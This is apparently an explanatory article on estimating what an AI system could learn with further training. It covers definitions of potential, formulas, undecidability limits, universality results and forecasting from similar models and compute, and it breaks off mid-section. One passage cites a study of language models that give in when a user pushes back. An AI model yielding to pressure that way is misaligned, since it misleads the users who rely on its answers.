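# Estimating what an AI system could learn: inference from similar systems, related abilities, environments and periods of time

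## What it means for an AI system to have potential

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's potential is what it could learn to do with further training or experience. Developers care about potential because they have to choose which of several partly trained systems to spend more money on. Regulators and safety researchers care because a system that fails at a dangerous task today may manage it after another month of training. A test measures what a system can do now, so anyone estimating its potential has to infer it from other evidence, such as how similar systems developed or how fast this one learns.

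People also distinguish between ability and potential in children. A six-year-old who has just learned to add cannot solve an equation, and neither can a pocket calculator, but people expect only the child to be able to nine years later. The child has considerable potential in algebra despite having no ability in it yet. How much potential depends on schooling, since a child with good lessons may be fluent in algebra at twelve, while one with no lessons may never encounter it.

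A newly trained language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, might get every question wrong in an exam on maritime insurance, then pass the same exam after a week of training on worked cases. Another model that also got every question wrong might go through the same training and still fail.

*Ability* means what a system can do now on a stated class of tasks, when tested in a stated way. *Potential* means the ability the system would reach after further learning. It is always relative to a target ability (the one whose future level someone wants to estimate), the environments in which the system might learn, and a period of time. A claim that a model has great potential is therefore not very informative unless it specifies all three.

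### How a model learns, and from what

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, general stage, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents. The result is a *base model*, which continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions are also common in documents.

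*Post-training* is any training that developers apply to a base model. In fine-tuning on examples, they supply good answers and adjust the parameters so that the model's answers become more like them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant or a programmer, and much of the argument about a model's potential is about how much post-training can change the model.

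During training, developers save copies of the system's parameters, called *checkpoints*. Each checkpoint preserves the system as it was at one moment. A developer with enough money can copy a checkpoint and train the copies differently. This makes AI systems unusual subjects for a study of potential, since nobody can raise the same child twice in different schools.

An *environment* is whatever the system learns from and acts in, including training data, tasks, rewards, teachers and tools. Suppose two companies post-train the same base model. One uses legal documents and pays lawyers to mark the answers, and the other uses programming exercises that a computer checks. They have put the model into different environments, and their systems will probably be good at different things. An *environment distribution* assigns a probability to each environment that a system might meet.

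Evaluators need a convention for separating ability from potential, because much of what looks like learning is a system showing what it could already do. Three worked examples in a prompt, or access to a calculator, can raise a model's score without changing its parameters. Evaluators call the effort to make a system show the most it can do *elicitation*, whether by prompts, tools or light training. When a model succeeds only after an hour of fine-tuning, the question of whether it learned the task or already had the ability may have no general answer. Evaluators can instead specify in the test procedure how much elicitation is permitted. If the rules allow fine-tuning on fifty examples, whatever the model can do after those fifty counts as ability, and whatever it could do only after more examples counts as potential.

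Potential, ability and performance correspond roughly to a division Aristotle made in *On the Soul*. He separated a person who could learn grammar, simply by being human, from a person who knows grammar but is not using it, and both from a person who is using it now. José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher on the evaluation of AI, writes in the book chapter *Cognitive Development and Potential* (2017), "Every ability is a potential." That is right in Aristotle's sense, because an ability is also something a system *would* show if somebody set it the task. But a system that has only the potential must change before it has the ability, whereas a system that already has the ability only needs to be set the task.

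Two subjects can have the same score but very different potentials. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, describes a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 to take IQ tests. They looked at certain kinds of test question beforehand and wrote routines for them. The program averaged about 96 across twelve tests, close to the human norm of 100, with scores ranging from 59 to 112.5. A person who scores 96 can go on to learn a trade or a second language, but a program that consists of hand-written routines does not improve with practice. Its potential at any target was therefore more or less its ability when its programmers finished it.

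### Potential intelligence in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem long before there were machines to test, and their vocabulary did not always help. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, wrote that in psychology "capacity" had become for all practical purposes a synonym of "ability". In Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer objects to treating the two words as synonyms. A car's trunk with a capacity of 15 cubic feet can hold that much even when it is empty, whereas an IQ score is like a count of the suitcases already in it. Turkheimer argues that calling the score a capacity has tempted people to read it as a measure of how much intelligence a person could hold.

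Turkheimer argues that a real measure of capacity would let a tester identify someone who functions poorly and say that this person could do much better. Turkheimer does not rule out such cases, but was still looking for a good example. The same challenge applies to AI.

Mahrer published *Potential intelligence* in 1958, with a subtitle announcing an approach from learning theory, and Thorp and Mahrer published *Predicting potential intelligence* a year later. In 1972 Little and Bailey used the title *Potential intelligence or intelligence test potential?*, which raises a fair question whatever the data in any particular case. If a psychologist predicts that a patient could score 115 instead of 95, and the patient later does, the patient may have become generally more capable or may have become better at the test. The same ambiguity arises when a model's score rises after training on questions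 that resemble the exam, so an estimate of potential needs a target ability as well as a target score.

Another response was to base predictions on watching people learn, rather than on the usual measures of what they can already do. Budoff's Learning Potential Method, the subject of *Learning potential approaches to the mentally retarded*, samples actual learning behaviour.

### Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's account

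*On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2013) cites all three papers on potential intelligence and extends the idea to machines. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe start from the premise that people usually judge animals, including humans, on what they could become. Many abilities appear only at a certain stage of development, and environment, training or education can speed up or spoil that development. When people call an ability potential, on this account, they usually have in mind how "quick and likely" its development would be, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe see no reason in principle why machines should differ.

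How quickly a system could learn an ability and how likely it is to learn it are separate quantities. One model might learn to prove theorems within a week in one training regime out of ten, and never in the other nine. Another might learn in all ten, but take a year. Which has the greater potential depends on whether the person asking can choose the regime and can wait. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe make this dependence on the distribution of environments explicit in their analysis.

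Definitions of potential exist for both non-interactive and interactive machines. In the ordinary sense of these terms, a non-interactive machine takes an input and computes an output, while an interactive one acts, receives a response and acts again. The difference affects what "environment" covers. During pretraining, a base model learns from a fixed body of text that doesn't change in response to its predictions. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts determine which rewards it receives, so the model partly shapes what it learns from.

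They also distinguish permanent from temporal potentials. A year earlier, *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (Hernandez-Orallo and Dowe, 2012) had called temporal potentials "transitory". In their plain sense, the terms separate an ability that a system can reach and keep from one that it can reach and lose again. The distinction matters in practice for neural networks, because a network that learns one task and then trains on another often gets worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that could write good Portuguese halfway through its training but not at the end had the potential for Portuguese in the transitory sense. If somebody saved the halfway checkpoint, the ability is still available in that copy.

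Universality, one of the two properties Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concentrate on (the other is intelligence), shows why a definition of potential must include time and probability. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. *Universality probability* defines it as universal if, for any other Turing machine, there is some input after which the first behaves like the second forever. An ordinary laptop comes close to this, within the limits of its memory, because one can install any program on it. In *Cognitive Development and Potential*, Hernández-Orallo asks whether a universal machine could acquire any ability if properly "educated", ignoring speed. If any input counts as education, the machine could acquire any computable ability, because the input can be a program that has the ability. Every laptop would then have the potential to do everything that any computer can do, and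 the word "potential" would no longer distinguish one system from another.

Potential is no longer trivial once it is defined relative to a period and a distribution of environments. Few environments contain a file that would let a laptop play chess at master level, and a learner that has to work out chess by itself needs time. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who proposed a general factor of intelligence called *g*, made a similar point in the remark that serves as the motto of the same chapter. He had compared *g* to an energy and came to prefer "power", which is energy divided by time.

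Universality can also be lost. Barmpalias and Dowe studied the universality probability, which Wallace had brought to their attention. It is the chance that a universal machine remains universal after an endless stream of random input. This is a mathematically exact example of a permanent property that depends on the environment, in this case a random one that is very poor for learning.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe end by asking whether engineers should make machines intelligent or potentially intelligent. Alan Turing had raised this question in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he proposed building something like a child's mind and then educating it. Makers of language models have in effect done some of both, since a base model already knows a great deal and is also the starting point for post-training.

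The theory is still at an early stage. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo noted that a system's abilities can change over time and that some seem to depend on others, as multiplication depends on addition, but described the analysis of such development, and of potential intelligence, as "in a very incipient stage". In a talk about future organisations of people, machines and hybrids of the two, Hernández-Orallo nonetheless argued that members' potential will need to be evaluated along with their behaviour to make these organisations more predictable and governable.

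### A working formula

For a model that somebody intends to train further, a simple formula is enough to work with. It is not Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's own:

Potential(s, D, t) = Σₑ D(e) · E[S(s, e, t)]

Here s is the system, e is an environment, D(e) is the probability that the system meets that environment, and t is the amount of further training. S(s, e, t) is the system's score on the target ability after it has learned in e for t. E marks an expected value, the average over many runs, because two runs of the same training can differ by chance. The potential is the sum of the expected scores in all the environments, each multiplied by the probability of that environment. When t is zero, the formula gives the system's present score.

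The formula has the same form as the one for average-case performance in *AI Evaluation*, where Hernández-Orallo weights a system's expected result on each problem by the problem's probability. That formula averages over problems for a fixed system, while this one averages over courses of training for a fixed test. Hernández-Orallo warns that if one problem is worth up to 1 point and another up to 10,000, the second will dominate any average. Using the same test after every course of training reduces this difficulty by keeping the scores on one scale. Ten points may still not mean the same everywhere on that scale, since moving from 85 to 95 may take far more learning than moving from 25 to 35.

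The formula measures the level a system can reach rather than how much it can improve. By this definition, a system that already scores 95 and will never improve has more potential than one that will climb from 10 to 60. In everyday speech, people sometimes use "potential" to mean only room to grow. For most decisions the level is more useful, because what a system can do to help or harm people depends on the level it reaches. Subtracting the present score from that level gives the gain.

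Treating all conceivable environments alike might seem fairer than choosing D, but systems can differ in potential only if we assume something about which environments are likely. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results about search and learning, imply that under certain distributions over all possible problems, including the uniform one, no method does better on average than any other. Hernández-Orallo points out that these conditions are not plausible for real-world problems, where a pattern and its exact opposite are seldom equally probable.

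Averages are the wrong tool for some purposes. A government that wants to know whether a model will become able to design a dangerous pathogen has little use for a mean score. It wants the chance that the model crosses a particular line:

Chance(s, D, t, θ) = Pr[S(s, e, t′) ≥ θ for some t′ ≤ t], with e drawn from D

Here θ (theta) is the threshold, and t′ is any moment up to t. This version stays closest to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's "quick and likely". It gives the likelihood that a system attains the ability within a fixed period t. The smallest t at which that likelihood reaches a chosen level, such as one half, measures how quickly the system attains it. The words "for some t′ ≤ t" mean that an ability counts even if the system loses it later. If the ability has to last, the definition would need to require that the score stay above θ from some moment on.

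A third question concerns what a determined trainer could get out of the system, and there the probabilities drop out:

Best(s, P, t) = the highest E[S(s, e, t)] over all environments e in P

P is the set of permitted environments, meaning those that the trainer could set up given a budget, a stock of data and any rules that apply. Without this restriction, the definition would again include the case of the laptop and its one perfect file. This version suits a model whose parameters anyone can download, since a person who misuses it will not choose an environment at random. Researchers can also report a best case without intending to. Hernández-Orallo observes that research teams often choose the problems on which they evaluate their own methods, so a supposed average can be a best case. Similarly, a developer who reports one successful training run in the team's favorite environment is reporting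 something near the best case.

### Two invented systems

Suppose two systems, A and B, now score 30 and 20 out of 100 on the target ability, and each might learn in one of three environments. The figures below are invented expected scores, and the last column is their average if the three environments are equally likely.

| System and training | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average |
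|---|---|---|---|---|
| A now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A after 10 units | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| A after 100 units | 55 | 45 | 35 | 45 |
| B now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B after 10 units | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B after 100 units | 40 | 60 | 90 | 63.3 |

A is the more able system today. At 10 units, it also has more potential than B, by 40 to 30. At 100 units, A's potential averages (55 + 45 + 35) / 3 = 45 and B's averages (40 + 60 + 90) / 3 = 63.3, so B has more potential by that measure. Which system has more potential therefore depends on the period.

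Suppose the threshold is 60 and, for simplicity, that each run gives exactly the expected score and scores never fall during training. A does not reach 60 in any environment within 100 units, so its chance is 0. B reaches it in environments 2 and 3, so its chance is 2/3. With a threshold of 40 and a period of 10 units, the order reverses, and A has a chance of 2/3 while B has a chance of 0.

If a trainer can use any of the three environments, the best scores at 100 units are 55 for A and 90 for B. If the trainer can use only environment 1, the scores are 55 and 40, and A is the better choice. B's average is 63.3, but its score could be anywhere from 40 to 90 depending on the environment. Changing the probabilities of the environments would also change both averages, sometimes enough to change the ranking.

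Hernández-Orallo and Dowe analyse the potential of environments as well as that of machines, and the columns of the same table show why the two are separate subjects. Environment 3 is the best environment for training B and the worst for training A. After 100 units it averages 62.5 over the two systems, against 47.5 for environment 1, but a developer who had only A to train would do better with environment 1.

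No tester ever has the full table. Someone who examines A and B today has their two present scores and perhaps, with extra resources, a few of the scores at 10 units. The scores at 100 units are missing because nobody has carried out that training, which is why potential is hard to measure directly. Testers can estimate the missing scores from four kinds of evidence.

- *Similar systems*, meaning systems close enough in design, size or training for their development to be informative, may already have gone through the training in question. If a close relative of B has reached 85 in environment 3, a forecast of 90 for B looks less fanciful.
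- Related abilities can be informative when the target rests on them, or when systems that are good at the one have tended to become good at the other.
- Results from varied environments, even after short training, give some idea of whether a system learns only under favourable conditions.
- Comparable periods of learning allow a comparison of pace. A tester can plot performance against the amount of training, which gives a *learning curve*, or can give copies of several systems the same short, standard dose of training, a *training trial*, and see how much each improves. In the table, 10 units in environment 1 take A from 30 to 50 and B from 20 to 30, and a tester who stopped there would back the wrong system for the average at 100.

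## Why potential cannot be measured directly

Training A and B and then testing them would supply their missing scores, but those scores would measure the abilities of systems that had changed, and would cover only the course of training that somebody chose. Intelligence tests for people have the same limit. In *Abilities and skills*, a chapter for the OECD, Ackerman observes that they assess current performance even when psychologists use them to predict. Ackerman also applies Aristotle's example of a block of bronze, which could become a statue, to machines. A processor and a robot arm have enormous potential but can do very little without software, and Ackerman doubts that discussing their potential helps much in predicting what they will do tomorrow.

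Five obstacles stand in the way of a direct measurement:

- A system lives through one history, while its potential concerns all the histories it might have had.
- Nobody can try every possible environment.
- Without a time limit, no procedure can give the right answer for every system.
- Testing a system can teach it something.
- Some of the methods that people will use to train it do not exist yet.

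No general procedure can determine what every system could learn, even in principle, and our ignorance of future training methods is in practice just as firm a limit. A child has only one history, and testing what a child can learn by teaching it changes the child. These limits can't be removed for a child, but for software, which can be copied and retrained, they are mostly a matter of resources. If there are infinitely many possible environments, testing a system in all of them to get an exact figure is impossible, though an approximation may only require a lot of resources.

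### One history and too many environments

If a developer trains B in environment 1, B ends with a score of 40, and nobody observes the 90 it would have reached in environment 3. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Each subject gets only one of the treatments, so nobody can observe both results. Medical researchers work around this by randomly assigning many patients to two treatments and comparing the averages. A similar trial of two schools could show which one does more for children on average, but not what a particular child would have achieved in the other school.

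Even someone who could rerun history would have too many environments to try. A teacher can put twenty courses in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and trying them all at one complete training run per second would take 77 billion years. If lessons can be of any length, the number of environments is infinite. A well-known measure of machine intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter has this problem, because it combines a system's results in all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. As Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) explain in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, a tester would have to leave the system in each of infinitely many environments for an infinite time to obtain the score. They therefore treat the measure as a definition of intelligence rather than a test.

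A tester can approximate a system's average score across environments if their probabilities are known. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100 and that the tester has tried environments that together carry 99% of the probability. The untried environments can then change the average by at most one point. This method does not work for the system's best score, because the system may excel in an environment that the tester has not tried.

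### The halting problem

No method can correctly determine, for every system, whether it would *ever* acquire an ability if training had no limit, because the halting problem also applies to learning. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that uses it to get a prediction about itself and then does the opposite.

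No test can determine, for every learner, whether it has the potential to pass an exam given unlimited time. For any program p, we can build a learner that runs one more step of p in each training session and gets every exam question wrong until p finishes. If p finishes, the learner switches to a second routine, which studies the material in the normal way and passes. This learner therefore has the potential to pass exactly when p finishes, so a test that worked for every learner would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

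*Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms* (Sehra, Flores and Montañez, 2021) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a learner will underfit forever, meaning that it never captures enough information from its data. The proof uses a learner with a single training example, a string of random bits whose last bit is the label to predict. The learner starts with a model that always answers 0, which contains no information about the example. It then simulates an arbitrary machine on an arbitrary input and memorises the example if that machine halts. The learner therefore underfits forever if and only if the machine never halts. The same argument would work if the learner went on to master a substantial ability, such as chess, instead of memorising one example.

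It is harder to establish that a system would never acquire an ability than that it eventually would. A tester who keeps training a system that would acquire the ability will eventually see it happen. But if the system never would, the tester may never be justified in saying so, because a learner that has failed for a thousand years could still acquire the ability at the next step.

The same argument works for almost any question about what a program computes. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no procedure can decide such a property for all programs unless every program has it or none does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which builds a machine that runs another program and, if that program finishes, computes a function with the property. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies the theorem to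 certificates of general ability and concludes that no computable procedure can judge every admissible agent correctly, even relative to stated tasks, a distribution over them and a budget. A budget alone does not help if the list of tasks is infinite, because a certifier can run an agent on only finitely many of them.

Turing's result requires unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed memory and no outside input must eventually halt or repeat an earlier state, so whether it halts is decidable in principle. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so waiting for a repeat is impractical. The result is less worrying for real models mainly because developers do not hide arbitrary programs inside their learners. Sehra and colleagues point out that their theorem still allows exact answers about special classes of learners, such as those of fixed capacity,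 and bounds on the probability of underfitting. The theorem excludes a predictor that handles every learner, always finishes and is never wrong, and people who forecast learning in practice accept that they will sometimes be wrong.

The question becomes decidable when training has a time limit. The tester can train the system for that period and measure its score, or simulate the training step by step. Either way, the tester must do all the computation that the training requires, and needs several runs if the training involves chance. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, implies that no method can use far fewer than t steps to work out what an arbitrary program will have done after t steps, although many particular systems are easier to predict.

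A system too small to contain an exact solution to a problem has to approximate one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, raises the possibility that, even for problems of practical interest, the only way to learn how good the approximations get, and how much computing they need, is to find them and run them. The paper concludes that forecasts of ability may have to start from experiments, with theory in a supporting role. If so, a forecast that takes little computing has to rely on regularities that people have observed in how systems learn, and those regularities may not always hold.

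### What a universal machine could learn

Removing the limits on the environment causes a different problem. A machine that can run any program could learn any computable ability in some environment, as Hernández-Orallo's question about "educating" a universal Turing machine showed, so potential defined this way can't be used to rank such machines.

*Cognitive Development and Potential* extends the question to people, who are in a way universal machines too, since they can carry out any program by hand with pencil, paper and enough patience. At one step a second, a billion steps would take a person almost 32 years, while an ordinary computer can do them in about a second. Few people would say that someone who can follow a chess program's instructions has the potential to be a grandmaster.

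*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) describes a single prompt that made gemini-1.5-pro-001, a Google model, correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a simple system for rewriting strings. That system can simulate a universal Turing machine, so the prompted model can too. The model uses a string of text as its memory. It reads from the front of the string through a moving window and adds its output to the end, and the string can grow without limit.

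In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and obtained the same result with a publicly available Llama 4 model. They then tried untrained networks, whose parameters were still random. English prompts would not work on these, so the researchers trained a separate encoder and decoder to translate the rewriting system's symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a minimum size, which depended on the design, the untrained networks followed all 1,857 rules.

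A leading model, which can cost over $100 million to train, is universal before that training begins, although the encoder and decoder do need training and may deserve some of the credit. If universality measured potential, the finished model would rank no higher than the random numbers its developers started from. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves *programmability*, or how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. They also argue that the failures other researchers have reported in language models cannot be due to inherent computational limits. That may be correct, but it is little help to a developer who has a month to get a behaviour from a model and doesn't know which prompt would produce it.

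Systems that can compute the same functions may still differ in what they can compute within a time limit. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs one fixed Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function if the prompt contains the right program. The Transformer has to write out its working, and for a program that runs in t steps on a Turing machine, it writes on the order of t log t tokens (short pieces of text). Leaving constants aside, a billion-step program would need roughly 30 billion tokens, which would take more than nine years at 100 tokens a second. A machine that runs the same program directly might finish within a few hours.

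Learners can differ by even larger factors. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, compares an agent that starts with the right building blocks of knowledge with one that has to find them by blind variation and testing. If the second agent lacks C bits of the necessary knowledge and must get R bits right at once to see any improvement, then in Raj's model it takes about 2ᴿ × C / 2R times as long to learn. Raj sets C at 400 million and R at 30, and assumes that the better-equipped agent learns as much in 25 years as an average person does. A billion blind searchers working in parallel would need about 170 million years to learn the same amount. The principles behind the model are hypotheses, and Raj picked the value of R for illustration, so the exact figure means little. But although both kinds of agent "could learn" the same things, only the better-equipped one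 has the potential to do so over any period that a developer cares about.

The likelihood of the environments matters as much as time. Suppose a model shows an ability only after one particular sequence of 20 text fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000. A random sequence of that length has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of matching it. Another model may show the same ability after any of a thousand ordinary requests. Both models have the ability in some environment, but under any reasonable distribution of environments, the second is far more likely to encounter one where it shows the ability.

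An endless random stream can also destroy a machine's universality, but it doesn't always do so. *Universality probability of a prefix-free machine* (Barmpalias and Dowe, 2012) proves that, for every universal prefix-free machine, the probability of staying universal is strictly between 0 and 1. Chris Wallace, a physicist and statistician at Monash University, had guessed that the machine would eventually lose its universality with probability 1, much as an individual who accumulates information might become set in particular ways.

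The probability that a universal machine stays universal while reading a random stream of bits is below 1 because the machine has to halt on some inputs, and after that nothing in the stream can make it run another program. To show that the probability is above 0, Barmpalias and Dowe construct a machine with reserved codes. For every input of length s that does not already contain a reserved code, they reserve one continuation more than 2s + 2 bits long, after which the machine behaves like a standard universal one. If a stream avoids all the reserved codes, then at every point a reserved code could still follow, so the machine remains universal. The codes take up at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 of all streams, so at least half of all streams avoid them. Any other universal machine can imitate this one after some finite input, so its probability of staying universal is also above 0.

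The chance that a universal machine stays universal can be as close to 0 or 1 as one likes, depending on the machine. For any stream that a program could generate, some universal machine stays universal on it and another does not. Barmpalias and Dowe also show that no program can compute the probability exactly, even if it can look up the answer to every case of the halting problem, so nobody can measure this potential exactly even though it is precisely defined.

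### Tests that teach

People tend to do better when they retake an intelligence test, partly because the first sitting was practice. This problem is worse when measuring potential, because the tester has to teach to see any learning. After a month of algebra lessons, a child is no longer a beginner, so the tester cannot find out how much the same child would have learned as a beginner with a different teacher.

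Taking an exam does not change a language model with fixed parameters, unless its operators let it keep notes or later train it on the transcripts. If the questions reach the web, they can also end up in the training data of later models, whose scores may rise because of this prior exposure.

### Training methods that nobody has invented

The best-case formula takes the highest expected score over a set P of permitted environments, and P grows whenever somebody invents a new way to train. An estimate made in 2020 of what post-training could do for a base model would probably not have accounted for the large-scale reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers that produced reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, so it could have been right about every method then in use and still have been much too low.

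Searching for future training methods by brute force is possible only in theory. Any method that runs on a computer is a program, so a tester could list all programs up to some length and try each for a fixed time. But there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of only 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of plain text. A tester also cannot draw a fair sample of the methods that people will actually invent, because nobody knows how likely each one is.

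A system that improves itself faces the same limit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two theorems about a system that can rewrite its own program. The first is that the system can reach every possible program. The second, which follows from Rice's theorem, is that no procedure can decide for every successor whether it meets a given standard of performance. The system may therefore be able to improve greatly without being able to tell in advance which change would produce the improvement. As with the halting problem, a test over a limited period is still possible, and the paper recommends designing for such tests.

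### Copying and restarting software

Most of these difficulties are familiar from research on children, but a developer can start any number of copies of an AI system from the same checkpoint and sample the ways it could develop. Raj uses this in a definition that could not be applied to a child, because it requires repeated trials that each start from an identical agent. An agent can efficiently learn a set of goals if its median cost over these trials stays below a target.

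A tester who holds a system's parameters can copy it, which removes the obstacle of the single history. One copy of B can go through environment 1 and another through environment 3, and the tester sees both results. Copying also prevents the test from contaminating the original, because the tester can give the lessons to a copy and then discard it. Money is then the main limit on overcoming these two obstacles. Copying does not stop test questions from leaking into later training data.

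Measuring potential directly can be expensive. Suppose a tester draws environments at random from D and wants the average score to within 5 points out of 100, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that assumes nothing about how the scores vary, guarantees this with 738 runs. If each is a complete training run at $100 million, together they cost almost $74 billion. Far fewer runs are needed when scores vary little, about 16 if the standard deviation is 10 points. Post-training runs are usually far cheaper than training a model from the start. Rare outcomes are harder to exclude. If 30 copies go through training and none crosses a dangerous threshold, the chance of crossing it could still be as high as 9.5%, at the same level of confidence.

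Testing many copies of an AI system shows only what they learn in environments the tester knows how to build, for as long as the tester can pay to run them. It cannot show what the system would learn through methods nobody has invented, or prove that it would never acquire an ability. Some environments are also difficult to reproduce. For example, a model that learned for a year from conversations with millions of users could be restarted from its original checkpoint, but the second copy would meet people who had already spent a year with the first.

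A full-length trial is also risky when the ability is dangerous. If a laboratory trains a copy of the system to the end to find out whether it could learn to design a pathogen, the trained copy may be able to design one.

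## Estimating potential from similar systems

A tester who cannot afford to finish training B, or does not want the trained system to exist, can look at similar systems that others have already trained. Insurers similarly base a new driver's premium on the accidents of other drivers of the same age.

The tester chooses a class of similar systems and records each member's score on the target ability, the environment it learned in and the amount of training it received. The tester then adjusts the scores for known differences from B, such as size. The average of the adjusted scores is the prediction, and their spread determines the margin of error.

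Suppose that five relatives of B have had 100 units of training in environment 3 and reached 85, 88, 78, 70 and 66. The two with the highest scores are twice B's size. In this family, doubling the size has usually added about 6 points, so the tester lowers their scores to 79 and 82. The five adjusted scores average 75, with a standard deviation of 6.7. If scores in the class follow a bell curve, the next member's score should fall within this range 95% of the time:

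75 ± 2.78 × 6.7 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 75 ± 20

The multiplier is 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96 because five scores estimate the spread only roughly, and the 1/5 allows for error in the average. B's expected score in the invented table was 90, so the prediction is 15 points too low, but 90 is inside the range. Fifty relatives with the same spread would narrow the margin to about 14 points. Adding more relatives would never bring it below 13, because members of the class differ from one another. The adjustment can also be wrong. If doubling the size adds 10 points rather than 6, the prediction falls by 1.6.

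All this assumes that B differs from the members of the class only as much as they differ from each other, and that the tester has a fair sample of them. Developers tend to publish the runs that went well, which makes the average too high and the spread too small. Members may also share an ancestor. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how eight language models give in when a user pushes back, includes three Llama models (from Meta) that share a parent, and warns that differences between them understate what independent training runs might show. If the scores of five relatives correlate with each other at 0.5, their average is only as reliable as the average of 1.7 unrelated systems.

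### The reference-class problem

Every model belongs to many classes. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is a descendant of that base model, a member of the Llama family, a model with 8 billion parameters, and a model trained with roughly 7 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Each class has its own record, so a prediction can depend on which class it is based on.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn asked how likely it was that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. The figures for fifty-year-old Englishmen give a different answer from the figures for people with tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That advice doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other,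 as with Llama models of all sizes and 8-billion-parameter models from all families. A class of models that match in every respect would contain only the model whose future is in question.

Defining probability as a frequency raises the problem of choosing a reference class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other main interpretations have the same problem, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. So a tester cannot avoid choosing a class by calling the forecast a personal judgment.

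The choice of similar system can matter a good deal for language models. In *Diversity over Scale* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote programs for machine-learning competitions. The final program from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family had a median error 8.9% lower than that of a small one, and was better in 15 of 20 competitions. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion, winning 10 of 21 competitions. Someone who estimated the benefit of extra size from Qwen would have expected too much of the large Llama. With only about 20 competitions per family, though, the difference between the families could partly be luck.

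Model families can also react differently to the same kind of training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) applied reinforcement learning in which the reward came from the model's own outputs instead of an answer key. The rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout for a Qwen model already fine-tuned on examples, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200 for the Qwen base model. Both Llama models eventually collapsed, the base model by step 40. The Llama models had 8 billion parameters and the Qwen models 1.5 billion, so the experiment does not separate the effect of family from that of size.

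Results can vary even between runs of the same model with the same training recipe. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models practised Countdown, a puzzle in which they use arithmetic to reach a target number, and tended to get stuck on a shortcut of only formatting the answer. With an adjusted recipe, two small Llama models each escaped the shortcut in two runs out of three. A forecaster who saw only one of those runs might have concluded that the recipe always worked or that it never did.

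A narrower class contains systems more like the model in question, but it gives the tester fewer cases to use. Forecasters who make many predictions can check their choice of class by collecting the cases in which, say, classes based on model family and model size gave very different forecasts, and seeing which was usually closer. They can then prefer that class in general, though it may still be the wrong one for the next model.

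### Predicting from training compute

Models trained with similar amounts of compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, form one of the broadest useful classes of similar systems. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how well models perform after post-training, given the compute used to train their base models. They combined about 5,000 existing test results with results for about 2,400 more models, most of which they tested themselves because public leaderboards had never included them.

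They estimated a *capability boundary*, a curve that should have 98% of models below it at every level of compute. For each benchmark, the curve has the form

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the logarithm of training compute, y₀ is the score at the bottom of the curve, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set where it rises and how steeply. The curve is S-shaped, never falls as compute increases, and levels off at the top.

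To fit the curve, Zhang and colleagues penalised it 49 times as heavily for each point by which a model scored above it as for each point by which a model scored below. Suppose 100 models have the same compute and 2 are above the curve. Raising the curve by one point saves 0.98 for each of those 2 and costs 0.02 for each of the other 98, so the saving and the cost are both 1.96. If more than 2 models were above the curve, raising it would reduce the total penalty, and if fewer were above, lowering it would. The best fit is therefore at the 98th percentile. (They used a slightly smoothed version of this penalty.)

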